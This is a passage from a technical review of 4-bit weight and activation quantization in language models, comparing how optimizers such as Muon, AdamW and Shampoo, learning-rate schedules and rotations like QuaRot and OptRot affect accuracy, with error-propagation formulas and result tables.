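| SOAP | 46.22% | 6.320 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, quantization raises the Muon model's perplexity from about 13 to 17,000. The AdamW and Shampoo models end up at 43 and 38, so even the best result is almost three times the original perplexity.

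Muon's W4A4 accuracy peaked at 50.6% in the 500-million-parameter model and then fell as the models grew, even though the unquantized models kept improving. AdamW's lead over Muon widened from 1.8 points at 350 million parameters to 4.6, 9.2 and finally 14.8 points at 1.5 billion.

In the smallest models, by contrast, AdamW had the lowest W4A4 accuracy of all six optimizers, at both 50 and 125 million parameters. SOAP beat AdamW at 125 million, which agrees with He and colleagues' 8-bit tests on models of that size, but SOAP came last at 760 million. Someone who chooses an optimizer by testing small models can therefore choose the wrong one for a larger model.

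Shampoo's advantage over AdamW is much less certain than AdamW's over Muon. Shampoo led by only 0.04 points at 760 million parameters and 1.4 points at 1.5 billion, and Vlassis and colleagues report no repeated runs. At 500 million parameters, the Shampoo model had the highest W4A4 accuracy of the six but also the highest loss, 5.219 against AdamW's 3.730. At the largest size, each training step with Shampoo also took 27% longer than with AdamW and needed 38% more memory.

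### What the outlier measures missed

Vlassis and colleagues calculated MMR and kurtosis for each token at the output of the last transformer block. Muon consistently had the lowest MMR and Shampoo the highest. Across the six 760-million-parameter models, neither MMR nor kurtosis correlated much with W4A4 accuracy.

This is surprising because, in 4-bit quantization with one scale per token, an MMR above 14 means that more than half of the token's values round to zero.

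But the measurement was taken at only one place in the model, and none of the linear layers inside the blocks takes its input from there. MMR can be low there even if the middle of the network has massive activations, because the last layers largely cancel them. It can also be low when the down-projection's input has severe outliers, because that input never appears in the residual stream.

Averaging over tokens can also exaggerate the problem. If 1% of tokens have an MMR of 2,000 and the rest have an MMR of 6, the average is about 26, even though rounding would badly damage few rows. Something similar may have happened with Shampoo. In one intermediate layer of the Shampoo model, the largest 1% of relative errors were big enough to dominate the average, and Vlassis and colleagues left them out of the average they plotted. If a few tokens also account for the high MMR, which nobody has checked,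 the model could have the largest outliers and still keep most of its accuracy.

The privileged-basis argument doesn't predict Shampoo's high MMR either. In its basic form, a Shampoo step is

L^(−1/4) · G · R^(−1/4)

where G is the gradient, and L and R accumulate GGᵀ and GᵀG over training. With no accumulation and G = UΣVᵀ, the two outer factors each cancel half of Σ and leave UVᵀ, which is Muon's update. Neither optimizer gives the coordinate axes a special role, yet their models were at opposite ends of the MMR ranking and, at the larger sizes, far apart in W4A4 accuracy.

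### How errors grow from layer to layer

Vlassis and colleagues' explanation is that an outlier measure gives some information about the error a layer adds, but none about how later layers affect that error. To separate these two effects, they split the network into modules, such as linear layers, normalization layers and activation functions, and followed the error through them.

Let x be a module's input in the original model and x̂ its input in the quantized model. Let f be the original module and f̂ the quantized one. The error at the output is

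Δ = f̂(x̂) − f(x)

It has two causes: the input changed and the module changed. One can account for them in either order:

Δ = [f̂(x̂) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f(x)]

Δ = [f(x̂) − f(x)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

In both lines, the first bracket is the effect of the changed input and the second is the effect of the changed module. The two orders give slightly different answers, so Vlassis and colleagues average them. Call the averaged input effect a and the averaged module effect b, so that Δ = a + b. The squared error relative to the size of the original output is then

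R = ‖a + b‖² / ‖f(x)‖² = A + B + C

A = ‖a‖² / ‖f(x)‖²

B = ‖b‖² / ‖f(x)‖²

C = 2 a·b / ‖f(x)‖²

A is the error inherited from earlier modules, B is the new error, and C is positive when the two reinforce each other and negative when they partly cancel. This split is exact for any module.

The gain of a module is its inherited error divided by the relative error that came in:

G = A / R_in, where R_in = ‖x̂ − x‖² / ‖x‖²

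A gain above 1 amplifies the incoming error, and a gain below 1 shrinks it. For a linear layer, the gain has a simple form. Write Δx for x̂ − x and ΔW for the rounding error in the weights. Averaging the effect of Δx on the original and rounded weights gives

a = (W + ½ΔW) Δx

A = ‖(W + ½ΔW) Δx‖² / ‖Wx‖²

Let ‖W‖ be the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Define two numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how close the layer comes to stretching the error and the original input as much as it can:

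cos φ = ‖(W + ½ΔW) Δx‖ / ( ‖W + ½ΔW‖ · ‖Δx‖ )

cos ψ = ‖Wx‖ / ( ‖W‖ · ‖x‖ )

Substituting these into A and dividing by R_in leaves

G = ( ‖W + ½ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ )² · ( cos φ / cos ψ )²

Vlassis and colleagues call the first factor the spectral ratio and the second the alignment ratio. In all six models the spectral ratio was close to 1, because rounding hardly changes the most a matrix can stretch a vector. The gain therefore depends mainly on how much the layer stretches the error compared with the signal. Suppose a layer can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 10 and stretches its usual input by 4. The gain is (0.2/0.4)² = 0.25 if the layer stretches the error by 2, and (0.5/0.4)² ≈ 1.56 if it stretches the error by 5.

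The formula for the gain treats the activation rounding error as the same for x and x̂, although a real quantizer rounds the two inputs differently. The A, B and C split doesn't need this simplification.

Small differences in gain matter because they compound. Ignoring C, each module turns an incoming error R into G · R + B. Consider two networks with 50 modules:

| Network | New error per module | Gain | Final relative error |
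|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.9 | 10% |
| Second | 0.5% | 1.05 | 105% |

The second network adds half as much error in every module, as a model with smaller outliers might, but its final error is larger than its signal.

In the 760-million-parameter models, A was much larger than B and C at almost every module. Linear layers had the highest gain in the Muon model and the lowest in the AdamW and Shampoo models. The difference came mainly from cos φ, because errors in the Shampoo model, and even more in the AdamW model, pointed away from the directions the weights stretch most. The final R correlated strongly with W4A4 accuracy, unlike MMR and kurtosis.

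The large values of A are weaker evidence that amplification matters than they seem. Inherited error is a running total, so it usually exceeds the error any single module adds. If all gains were 1 and every module added the same error, the hundredth module would inherit 99 times as much as it added. Halving the error each module adds would still halve the total. The differences in gain between optimizers are better evidence, but Vlassis and colleagues say only that Muon's high gain "possibly" explains its poor results.

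The correlation with R also calls for caution because it rests on six models of one size. Calculating R requires running the quantized model and comparing it with the original, so R measures damage that quantization has already done. It should therefore correlate with accuracy more closely than a measurement on the unquantized model does. Engineers can use R partway through training to predict whether a model will stay accurate after quantization, but only if they quantize a checkpoint.

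In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied weight-only quantization. They separated new errors from propagated ones and found that layers can shrink, preserve or amplify the errors they receive. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that trained blocks partly cancel inherited errors. But larger models amplified errors less, which makes the deterioration of the larger Muon models more puzzling.

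Zhou and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that R would work for comparing models of different sizes. They tested whether the model with less internal error also kept more of its accuracy. When they compared model sizes using the ratio of total signal energy to total error energy, this held 47.7% of the time, which is about chance. Using typical channels instead raised this to 88–89%. R is a different quantity, but it also compares total error energy with total signal energy.

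It isn't clear why Muon produces a high gain. One conjecture is that Muon makes every direction of an update equally strong, which could make the singular values of the weight matrices more equal. A square matrix whose singular values are all equal scales every vector by the same factor, so its gain is 1 whatever the direction of the error. A matrix with a few large singular values can have a much lower gain if the signal lies along the corresponding directions and the error doesn't. But more equal singular values should also raise cos ψ, and Vlassis and colleagues found similar cos ψ for every optimizer except AdamW, where it was lower.

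### The same optimizers with rounding during training

Muon's disadvantage nearly disappears when the model trains with 4-bit weights and activations. Vlassis and colleagues tested this with QuEST, a QAT method that applies a Hadamard transform to the inputs and weights of each linear layer, then picks the clipping ratio that minimizes the squared rounding error. In the backward pass, QuEST blocks gradients for values far outside the clipping range.

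| 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, W4A4 QAT | Loss, 16 bits | Loss, W4A4 QAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 67.93% | 66.82% | 2.627 | 2.655 |
| Muon | 69.19% | 67.08% | 2.612 | 2.651 |
| Shampoo | 68.16% | 67.34% | 2.622 | 2.640 |

The Muon model still loses the most accuracy, 2.1 points against 1.1 for AdamW and 0.8 for Shampoo. But it starts from a higher score, so it finishes slightly ahead of AdamW, whereas after plain rounding it was almost 15 points behind.

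Unlike plain rounding, QuEST trains the model to tolerate rounding and applies a Hadamard transform. Vlassis and colleagues didn't test the transform on the finished models, so it's unclear which of the two improved Muon's results.

Shampoo lost the least accuracy at the three largest sizes, though not at the three smallest. To compare the optimizers across sizes, Vlassis and colleagues fitted the loss with

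L = A′ / (N · ρ)^α + E

where N is the number of parameters, and A′, α and E are constants fitted for each optimizer. The parameter efficiency ρ is 1 for 16-bit training. For W4A4 training, it gives the size of the 16-bit model with the same loss, as a fraction of the quantized model's size.

| Optimizer | Parameter efficiency ρ at W4A4 |
|---|---|
| Shampoo | 0.879 ± 0.018 |
| AdamW | 0.863 ± 0.003 |
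| Scion | 0.856 ± 0.010 |
| Muon | 0.852 ± 0.010 |
| SOAP | 0.822 ± 0.010 |
| PSGD | 0.739 ± 0.049 |

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained at W4A4 should thus match a 16-bit model with about 1.27 billion parameters if both use Muon, or 1.31 billion if both use Shampoo. The exact order of the top four ρ values isn't reliable, because they are close compared with their uncertainties and the fit became unstable when Vlassis and colleagues left out the largest model. Each ρ also compares an optimizer with its own 16-bit results, so a high value means that the optimizer loses little from quantization, not that it produces the best 4-bit model.

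### Kurtosis in the Outlier-Safe ablation

Park and colleagues' six models provide a second check on whether outliers predict W4A4 performance. Ordered from lowest kurtosis (0.04) to highest (1,819), their perplexities after plain W4A4 rounding were 19.4, 43.3, about a million, 99.7, 934 and about 100,000. Excluding the third model, perplexity rises with kurtosis, as expected.

The exception is the third model, in which Muon also trained the embeddings. Its kurtosis was 361, far below plain Muon's 1,575, yet it did worse at W4A4. Both models were unusable there, so the gap between a million and 934 means little by itself. But the third model also did worse in a setting where both still worked. With 8-bit activations and a Hadamard transform at the down-projection, quantization raised its loss by 0.27 nats, compared with 0.12 for plain Muon.

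With the same transform at W4A4, the perplexities, again in order of rising kurtosis, were 13.4, 33.7, 24.5, 22.1, 15.7 and about 30,000. The model with the lowest kurtosis still has the best perplexity and the one with the highest has the worst, but among the four in between, perplexity falls as kurtosis rises, contrary to expectation. Their accuracies don't follow this pattern as closely, since the first and last of the four are equally accurate.

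The location of the outliers may explain part of this. The transform acts only at the down-projection, yet it reduced the third model's perplexity from a million to 24.5, so most of the damage must have involved that layer. Park and colleagues don't specify which activations their kurtosis figures describe. If the figures come mainly from the residual stream, they wouldn't reflect the source of this model's high perplexity.

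Kurtosis is also a poor guide to how one model's W4A4 accuracy changes during training. The full OSP model's kurtosis stayed low through a trillion training tokens. Its W4A4 perplexity with round-to-nearest quantization was about 19.5 after 100 billion tokens, but Park and colleagues later report 45.9, apparently for the trillion-token model.

*When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for weights. The kurtosis of a model's weights fell late in training as its losses from 4-bit weight rounding grew sharply. The paper concludes that accumulating outliers can't be the cause. That may be right for the weights, but the correlation was weak (−0.26), and weight kurtosis doesn't show whether activation outliers were also growing.

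### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Vlassis and colleagues seem to show that Muon is bad for W4A4, and Park and colleagues' plain Muon model also failed. Park and colleagues' successful model combined Muon with single-scale normalization and an embedding projection, so their plain model is the fair comparison. Xu likewise cautions that the optimizer's contribution has to be separated from these changes.

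| | Vlassis and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 30 billion | 100 billion |
| Architecture | Modified OLMo2, squared ReLU | Llama, SwiGLU |
| Embeddings | Shared with the output layer | Trained with Adam, except in one version |
| Learning rate | Tuned for each optimizer | 0.005 for Adam, 0.0005 for Muon |
| Outlier measure | MMR and kurtosis at the last block's output | Kurtosis, location not specified |
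| Adam, perplexity at W4A4 | 43 | About 100,000 |
| Plain Muon, perplexity at W4A4 | About 17,000 | 934 |

In both studies, switching only the optimizer to Muon leaves a model of this size unusable after plain W4A4 rounding. The results for Adam conflict, as it does even worse than Muon in one study and far better in the other. The studies also differ on how much Muon reduces outliers. It gave the lowest MMR in Vlassis and colleagues' tests, but lowered kurtosis only from 1,819 to 1,575 in the ablation.

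Several differences could have made Vlassis and colleagues' AdamW models easier to quantize. Vlassis and colleagues trained on less than a third as many tokens as Park and colleagues and used tuned learning rates, whereas Park and colleagues used a very high rate for Adam. OLMo2 also normalizes the output of each attention and feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiments, an extra normalization at that point removed most of the massive activations. Neither study varied these factors one at a time to test whether they kept AdamW's outliers moderate.

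The embeddings are harder to compare. Vlassis and colleagues use one matrix for both the embeddings and the output layer, and don't specify which optimizer trained it in their Muon models. The choice could matter, because changing only the embeddings' optimizer changed kurtosis more than fourfold in Park and colleagues' ablation.

Large values at the down-projection could account for Muon's failure in both studies. A Hadamard transform there rescued Park and colleagues' plain Muon model, and QuEST, which rescued Muon in the other study, includes such a transform. Squared ReLU also turns an input of 20 into 400, so the down-projection can receive extreme values even when the residual stream has few outliers. But if this explanation is right, new errors at the down-projection should be large, and Vlassis and colleagues found that new errors played a minor role at nearly every module. Keeping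 only the down-projection of their Muon model in 16 bits would test the explanation directly.

Muon doesn't seem to make weights harder to round. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), 4-bit weight-only quantization raised the perplexity of a 70-million-parameter model by 10.96% after training with Muon and by 11.12% after training with AdamW. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) fine-tuned models with each optimizer, and those tuned with Muon lost less under GPTQ on six of eight benchmarks, including one where the Muon model had slightly higher activation kurtosis. These results suggest that the activations cause Muon's trouble at W4A4, but the first result comes from a very small model, and in Vlassis and colleagues' 50-million-parameter models, Muon beat AdamW even at W4A4.

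A plausible reading of both studies is that severe outliers are enough to ruin a model at W4A4, but when outliers are moderate, their location and how layers pass on errors matter more than their overall amount. This would explain why kurtosis identifies the best model in Park and colleagues' ablation but ranks the middle ones poorly, and why AdamW fails in one study but does well in the other. But nobody has measured the gain of an OSP model, so we don't know whether the changes to normalization and embeddings only reduce the new errors or also stop Muon's layers from amplifying them.

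## Can one training choice help 4-bit weights and hurt 4-bit activations?

Some choices help 4-bit weights but hurt 4-bit activations, or the reverse. Training with 4-bit activations can leave a model's weights harder to round, and a rotation chosen to suit the weights can make a finished model worse at W4A4. A high learning rate may be another example, because it makes weight-only quantization more accurate but enlarges outliers. The studies of learning rate didn't test the same models both ways, though, so that conflict is still a guess.

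### Learning rate and weight-only error

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and most training runs lower it over time. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over the whole run, while a warmup–stable–decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run and cuts it sharply near the end.

In October 2025, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested how this affects quantization. They took checkpoints from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and used GPTQ to round the weights to 3 and 4 bits. The activations stayed in 16 bits. They measured the relative rise in loss:

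error = (loss with rounded weights / original loss) − 1

The pattern is clearest in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its error rose early in training, then stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. When the rate began to fall, the error jumped far above any earlier level, even as the unrounded model improved. In the OLMo2 models, the error grew slowly during a cosine schedule and sharply during a short final decay. The errors in two other models, Apertus and Amber, were erratic but also rose as the learning rate fell.

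Open models differ in many ways, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained 160-million-parameter models on up to 100 billion tokens, changing one setting at a time. Higher peak learning rates gave lower error after quantization. A peak of 0.003 did better than 0.001 even when the unquantized models had similar losses. They saw the same ordering in OLMo2-7B when they trained it at four different learning rates for 250 billion tokens, then decayed the rate over another 50 billion.

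Averaging checkpoints also helped, giving some of the benefit of a decaying learning rate without lowering the rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model at a constant rate and averaged its five latest checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart. Before quantization, the averaged model had a higher loss than models whose learning rate had decayed, but with 3-bit weights it had a lower loss than any of them.

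### The flat-minimum explanation

Suppose rounding changes a model's weights by δ. At the end of training the gradient is small, so for a small δ the loss rises by about

½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the rounding errors are independent, with an average of zero and a mean square of σ², the expected rise is

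½ σ² · trace(H)

A flat minimum has a small trace, so the same rounding error costs less.

In the 160-million-parameter models, the trace stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate decayed, much as the quantization error did. Higher peak rates led to smaller traces. Rounding errors were larger in the high-rate models, but the flatter loss more than offset the increase. For example, if δ doubles and the curvature falls to a tenth, the increase in loss is 0.4 times as large.

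Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they observed flatness and robustness together but didn't vary flatness on its own. They tested one alternative explanation, the growth in gradients that usually occurs late in training, but a variant of AdamW that dampens this growth left the quantization error almost unchanged.

### Why the conflict is unproven

Vlassis and colleagues found that higher learning rates increased the max-to-median ratio (MMR) with every optimizer they tried. If larger outliers make activations harder to round, a high learning rate would help at W4A16 and might hurt at W4A4.

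That last step is weak. The same study found that MMR hardly predicted W4A4 accuracy across optimizers. It also reports W4A4 accuracy by optimizer, not by learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues didn't round activations to 4 bits, and the two studies used different architectures and training data.

Flatness might even help with activation errors. For a single token x, rounding the activations changes a layer's output by WΔx. Changing the weights by

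(WΔx)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

would have exactly the same effect. Activation rounding therefore acts like a weight error that differs from token to token, and a model that tolerates one may tolerate the other. But if an outlier makes most of a row round to zero, the equivalent weight change may be too large for the Hessian estimate to hold.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used quantization-aware training on a 145-million-parameter model at W4A4, with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.004. The loss gap to 16-bit training barely changed across these rates. They report a gap of 0.60 to 0.65, but their formula predicts about 0.07, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. A model trained with rounding can adapt to it, so this result doesn't show how learning rate would affect a model quantized only after training.

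### Does more training data make weights harder to round?

Two papers from 2024 blamed long training for poor results after quantization. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, used GPTQ to round the weights of Pythia checkpoints to 2, 3 and 4 bits. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters and had seen up to 206 billion tokens. The fitted formula for the rise in loss is

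extra loss = 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits. Ten times as much data makes the extra loss 3.4 times as large. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the formula predicts that 4-bit weights would add about 1.1 nats, tripling perplexity. Kumar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Precision*.

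Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model has to tolerate variation early in training because its weights are still changing a lot. Late in training, they suggest, the weights barely move, so rounding pushes them outside their recent range. But a falling learning rate would also make the weights move less, and checkpoints from one run differ in learning rate as well as in data.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues separated the effect of learning-rate decay from that of the amount of training data. They trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and branched off at several points between 12 and 82 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero in each branch. After the decay, all the branches had similar quantization error, as did the full 100-billion-token run. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a cosine schedule, error again grew with the amount of data.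 With a warmup–stable–decay schedule, it grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and not at all at 160 million.

The schedule therefore explains much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it. The models in the controlled experiments were tiny, and the smaller one still became harder to round with more training data. SmolLM3's long plateau is better evidence that a large model can train on trillions of tokens without a steady rise in error, at least until the learning rate falls.

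Longer training also seems to affect weights more than activations. The table shows how much the loss gap to 16-bit training grew between 10 and 100 billion tokens in the QAT runs of Chen, Zhang and colleagues:

| Precision during training | Average growth in the loss gap |
|---|---|
| W4A16 | 43% |
| W16A4 | 12% |
| W4A4 | 22% |

Quantizing activations still caused a larger gap than quantizing weights, but with groups of 32 the ratio of the activation gap to the weight gap fell from 1.67 at 100 training tokens per parameter to 1.20 at 1,000. If the fitted trends continued, the two gaps would be equal at about 4,000 tokens per parameter. These runs don't separate the effect of data from that of the schedule, so the criticism of the 2024 papers may apply here too.

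Growing weight error could also help explain why Park and colleagues' outlier-free model lost more accuracy at W4A4 after a trillion tokens, even though its kurtosis stayed low. This is speculation, because they tested weight and activation precision separately only on the models trained on 100 billion tokens.

### Regularization and number formats

The idea that ordinary training settings affect quantization is older. In 2023, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues challenged the view that large models inevitably develop harmful outliers in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*. They trained 6-billion-parameter models with different settings for up to 75,000 steps, then rounded weights and activations to 8 bits. The table shows the average relative change in score on eight tasks, where a negative number means the score fell.

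| Setting | Values tried | Change at W8A8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, without gradient clipping | 0.1 / 0.01 / 0.001 | −0.09% / −0.26% / −1.36% |
| Dropout | 0 / 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.8 | +0.32% / +0.31% / −0.27% / −0.57% |
| Gradient clipping, with weight decay of 0.001 | on / off | +0.41% / −1.36% |
| Training format, with weight decay of 0.1 | bfloat16 / float16 | +0.32% / −0.76% |
| Training format, with weight decay of 0.01 | bfloat16 / float16 | +0.77% / −1.73% |

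Dropout randomly switches off some activations during training, and gradient clipping limits the size of each gradient. The bfloat16 format covers a wider range of magnitudes than float16 but has less precision.

The differences are small, and some models scored slightly higher after rounding, which is probably noise. The settings also interact. Stronger weight decay helped without gradient clipping, but with clipping and bfloat16, the model with weaker decay did better.

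Training in float16 seems to have hurt both weights and activations. In one attention layer, the rounding error in the activations was 6.9 times as large as in the bfloat16 model. The weight matrix's spectral norm was also four times as large, so it could amplify that error more.

Ahmadian and colleagues combined the most favourable settings in a 52-billion-parameter model, whose average score changed by less than 0.3% at W8A8. This was the only model they tested with 4-bit weights, and its score fell by 3.6% with activations left unquantized (W4A16). They didn't compare the individual settings at W4A16 or report W4A4 results, so their experiment can't show whether any setting helps 4-bit weights but hurts 4-bit activations.

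Weight decay may help both 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, among models with similar losses, stronger weight decay reduced GPTQ error at 3 and 4 bits, though less than a higher learning rate did. But Fishman and colleagues' theory links weight decay to the alignment of the gate and up weights in SwiGLU models, and this alignment produces extreme values. Ahmadian and colleagues' models used GELU, an activation function without a gate, so they couldn't have shown this problem.

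### A withdrawn comparison of Muon and Adam

*Advancing Model Refinement*, from January 2026, once looked like evidence that an optimizer could change a model's robustness without changing its weight distribution. It fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, supposedly with Muon in one condition and Adam in the other. Weight kurtosis was about 4.60 in both conditions, while activation kurtosis was about 150 and differed by up to 2.6. Quantization hurt the Muon condition less on most benchmarks, but on CommonsenseQA it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points in the Muon condition and 1.0 in the Adam condition.

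A correction notice in the second version withdraws the comparison. The training software had silently replaced both optimizers with AdamW, so neither condition used Muon. According to the notice, repeated GPTQ quantizations of the same model can also differ by several points, which is more than most of the reported effects.

The withdrawn study would have provided little evidence about 4-bit activations even if it had stood, because it tested W4A16, which keeps activations at 16 bits. Its withdrawal also weakens the case that Muon leaves weights easy to round, since the remaining evidence comes mainly from a 70-million-parameter model.

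### A rotation that suits the weights

The clearest measured trade-off comes from a choice made after training. Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman (2025), in *OptRot*, looked for rotations that make weights easier to round. They measure weight outliers by a matrix's incoherence:

μ = √(mn) · max|W| / ‖W‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and the matrix has m rows and n columns. This is the crest factor of the whole matrix. The maximum is awkward to optimize, so OptRot minimizes the sum of the fourth powers of the rotated weights instead. It needs no sample text and ignores the activations.

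But the rotation also changes the activations, because the layer's output stays the same only if the weights and activations rotate together. For example, the weight row (2, 0) and the activation row (3, 3) have a dot product of 6. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the rows to (1.41, −1.41) and (4.24, 0). Their dot product is still 6, but the weights are now equal in size and one activation holds all of its row's magnitude.

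The table gives WikiText perplexity for two Llama models, with GPTQ for the weights and round-to-nearest for the activations. QuaRot uses fixed Hadamard rotations, whereas SpinQuant learns its rotations while rounding the activations to 8 bits.

| Model | Rotation | W4A16 | W4A8 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 11.78 | 13.03 | 367 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | QuaRot | 8.36 | 8.37 | 9.96 |
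| Llama-3.2-3B | SpinQuant | 8.37 | 8.34 | 9.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | OptRot | 8.28 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.47 | 7.65 | 75.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QuaRot | 6.72 | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SpinQuant | 6.71 | 6.72 | 7.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OptRot | 6.64 | 6.65 | 8.38 |

OptRot is the best of these rotations at W4A16 and W4A8 but the worst at W4A4. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it beats SpinQuant by 0.01 nats with unquantized activations but loses to it by 0.07 nats with 4-bit activations. It is still far better than no rotation. On a 1-billion-parameter model, OptRot also has worse perplexity than SpinQuant at W4A4, though its benchmark accuracy is slightly higher.

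SpinQuant's training on rounded activations can't fully explain the difference, because QuaRot, which doesn't learn its rotations, also beats OptRot at W4A4. The more likely reason is that a Hadamard rotation spreads activation outliers well, and adjusting it to suit the weights undoes some of that spreading. Gadhikar and colleagues propose such a trade-off, but they didn't test W16A4, which would measure the activation error on its own.

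A version of OptRot that uses activation statistics did no better at W4A4 on the 8-billion-parameter model, with a perplexity of 8.50. Those statistics estimate how much the activations amplify weight errors, not how well the activations fit a 4-bit grid.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the learning-rate question would quantize the same checkpoints in three ways. Write L for the loss at each precision and L₁₆ for the loss before quantization:

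weight cost = L(W4A16) − L₁₆

activation cost = L(W16A4) − L₁₆

interaction = L(W4A4) − L₁₆ − weight cost − activation cost

Suppose a higher learning rate reduced the loss added by 4-bit weights from 0.06 to 0.04 nats but raised the loss added by 4-bit activations from 0.20 to 0.30 nats. An engineer who tested only W4A16 would choose the higher rate, and the model would probably be worse at W4A4. Outliers also magnify weight errors, so the two losses may not simply add up, and their combined effect needs to be measured separately.

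None of these studies reports this test for learning rate, schedule or checkpoint averaging. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used all three precisions, but they trained each model with its own kind of rounding, so they weren't comparing copies of one checkpoint. Park and colleagues tested weight and activation precision separately on finished models, and found that one set of training changes helped with both.

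For a fair comparison, the checkpoints should have the same loss before quantization, as in Vlassis and colleagues' optimizer tests. They should also come from several training runs, and each should go through GPTQ more than once, given how much repeated quantizations can vary. Part of the work needs no new pretraining because checkpoints from before and after SmolLM3's learning-rate decay already exist. Rounding their activations as well as their weights would show whether the jump in weight error comes with a change in activation error.

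## What does training without outliers add to rotations and block-scaled 4-bit formats?

Training without outliers greatly improves accuracy at W4A4, but adds only a little if engineers also rotate the finished model. In the trillion-token comparison by Park and colleagues, the outlier-free model led the ordinary one by 5.8 nats with plain rounding but by only 0.09–0.14 nats after a full rotation. Newer formats that give every 16 or 32 values their own scale limit the damage from outliers even without a rotation, so training without outliers probably improves accuracy less in those formats.

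### SmoothQuant

SmoothQuant rescales channels in the same way as AWQ, but to shrink large activations instead of to protect important weights. In its usual setting, it divides channel j's activations, and multiplies the matching weights, by the factor

sⱼ = √( max|Xⱼ| / max|Wⱼ| )

where max|Xⱼ| is the channel's largest activation in a calibration sample and max|Wⱼ| is the largest weight in its column. After the rescaling, these two maxima are equal.

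Suppose one channel reaches 60, the others reach 1, and the largest weight in every column is 0.6. The factor is 10 for the large channel and 1.29 for the others. The activations now reach 6 in the large channel and 0.77 in the rest, so the ratio between them has fallen from 60 to 7.7. But the ratio between the largest weights in the corresponding columns has risen from 1 to 7.7.

A ratio of 7.7 does little harm at 8 bits. At 4 bits the step is 6/7 = 0.86, so the ordinary channels can use only three levels: −0.86, 0 and 0.86. On Llama-2-7B, Jokar reports a W4A4 perplexity of 83.12 with SmoothQuant and round-to-nearest weights, compared with 5.47 before quantization.

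### How a Hadamard rotation spreads an outlier

The usual choice of rotation is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude. Larger Hadamard matrices can be built from smaller ones:

H₂ = (1/√2) · [ 1, 1 ; 1, −1 ]

H₂ₙ = (1/√2) · [ Hₙ, Hₙ ; Hₙ, −Hₙ ]

Semicolons separate the rows of the 4-by-4 matrix, and every entry is ½ or −½. The table shows how the matrix changes four activations, one of them an outlier, when they share a 4-bit scale.

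| | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Values to round | 1, −1, 1, 20 | 10.5, −8.5, −10.5, 10.5 |
| Step | 2.86 | 1.5 |
| Rounded values | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 10.5, −9, −10.5, 10.5 |
| Rounded values in the original coordinates | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 0.75, −0.75, 0.75, 20.25 |
| Total squared error | 3 | 0.25 |

The rotation makes the outlier slightly less accurate but keeps the three small values from being lost. In practice, the activations stay rotated because the weights include the same rotation.

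The benefit grows with the number of channels. Without a rotation, the crest factor of a row with d channels can be as high as √d. If the engineer flips the sign of each channel at random before applying the Hadamard matrix, each new value is a sum of d terms of the form ±xᵢ/√d. Such a sum behaves much like a sample from a Gaussian, and the largest of d Gaussian samples is only a few times their typical size. The expected crest factor is then at most

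√( 2 ln(2d) )

Jokar describes this as a reduction from order √d to order √(log d). The table gives the formula's values for rows and blocks of different sizes.

| Values sharing a scale | Largest possible crest factor | Upper limit on the expected crest factor after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 64 | 4.2 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

The c²/588 estimate puts 4-bit rounding noise at about 3% of the signal for a crest factor of 4.2. The last two rows also show why a rotation helps less when only 16 or 32 values share a scale.

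### Where QuaRot and SpinQuant put the rotations

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, rotate the residual stream without adding any work at run time. This is possible because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Once the normalization gains have moved into the next weight matrices,

RMSNorm(xR) = RMSNorm(x)R

for any rotation R. An engineer can therefore build the rotation into every matrix that writes to the stream or reads from it, once, before anyone uses the model. For Llama-2-70B this took five minutes on one GPU, and quantizing the weights with GPTQ took another two hours.

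Inputs computed within a block are harder to rotate. SwiGLU multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so a rotation of the result can't be merged into the weights that precede it. QuaRot applies a Hadamard transform to the down-projection's input for every token at runtime. With a fast algorithm, this takes about d · log₂ d operations instead of d². For 4,096 channels, that is roughly 49,000 operations rather than 16.8 million.

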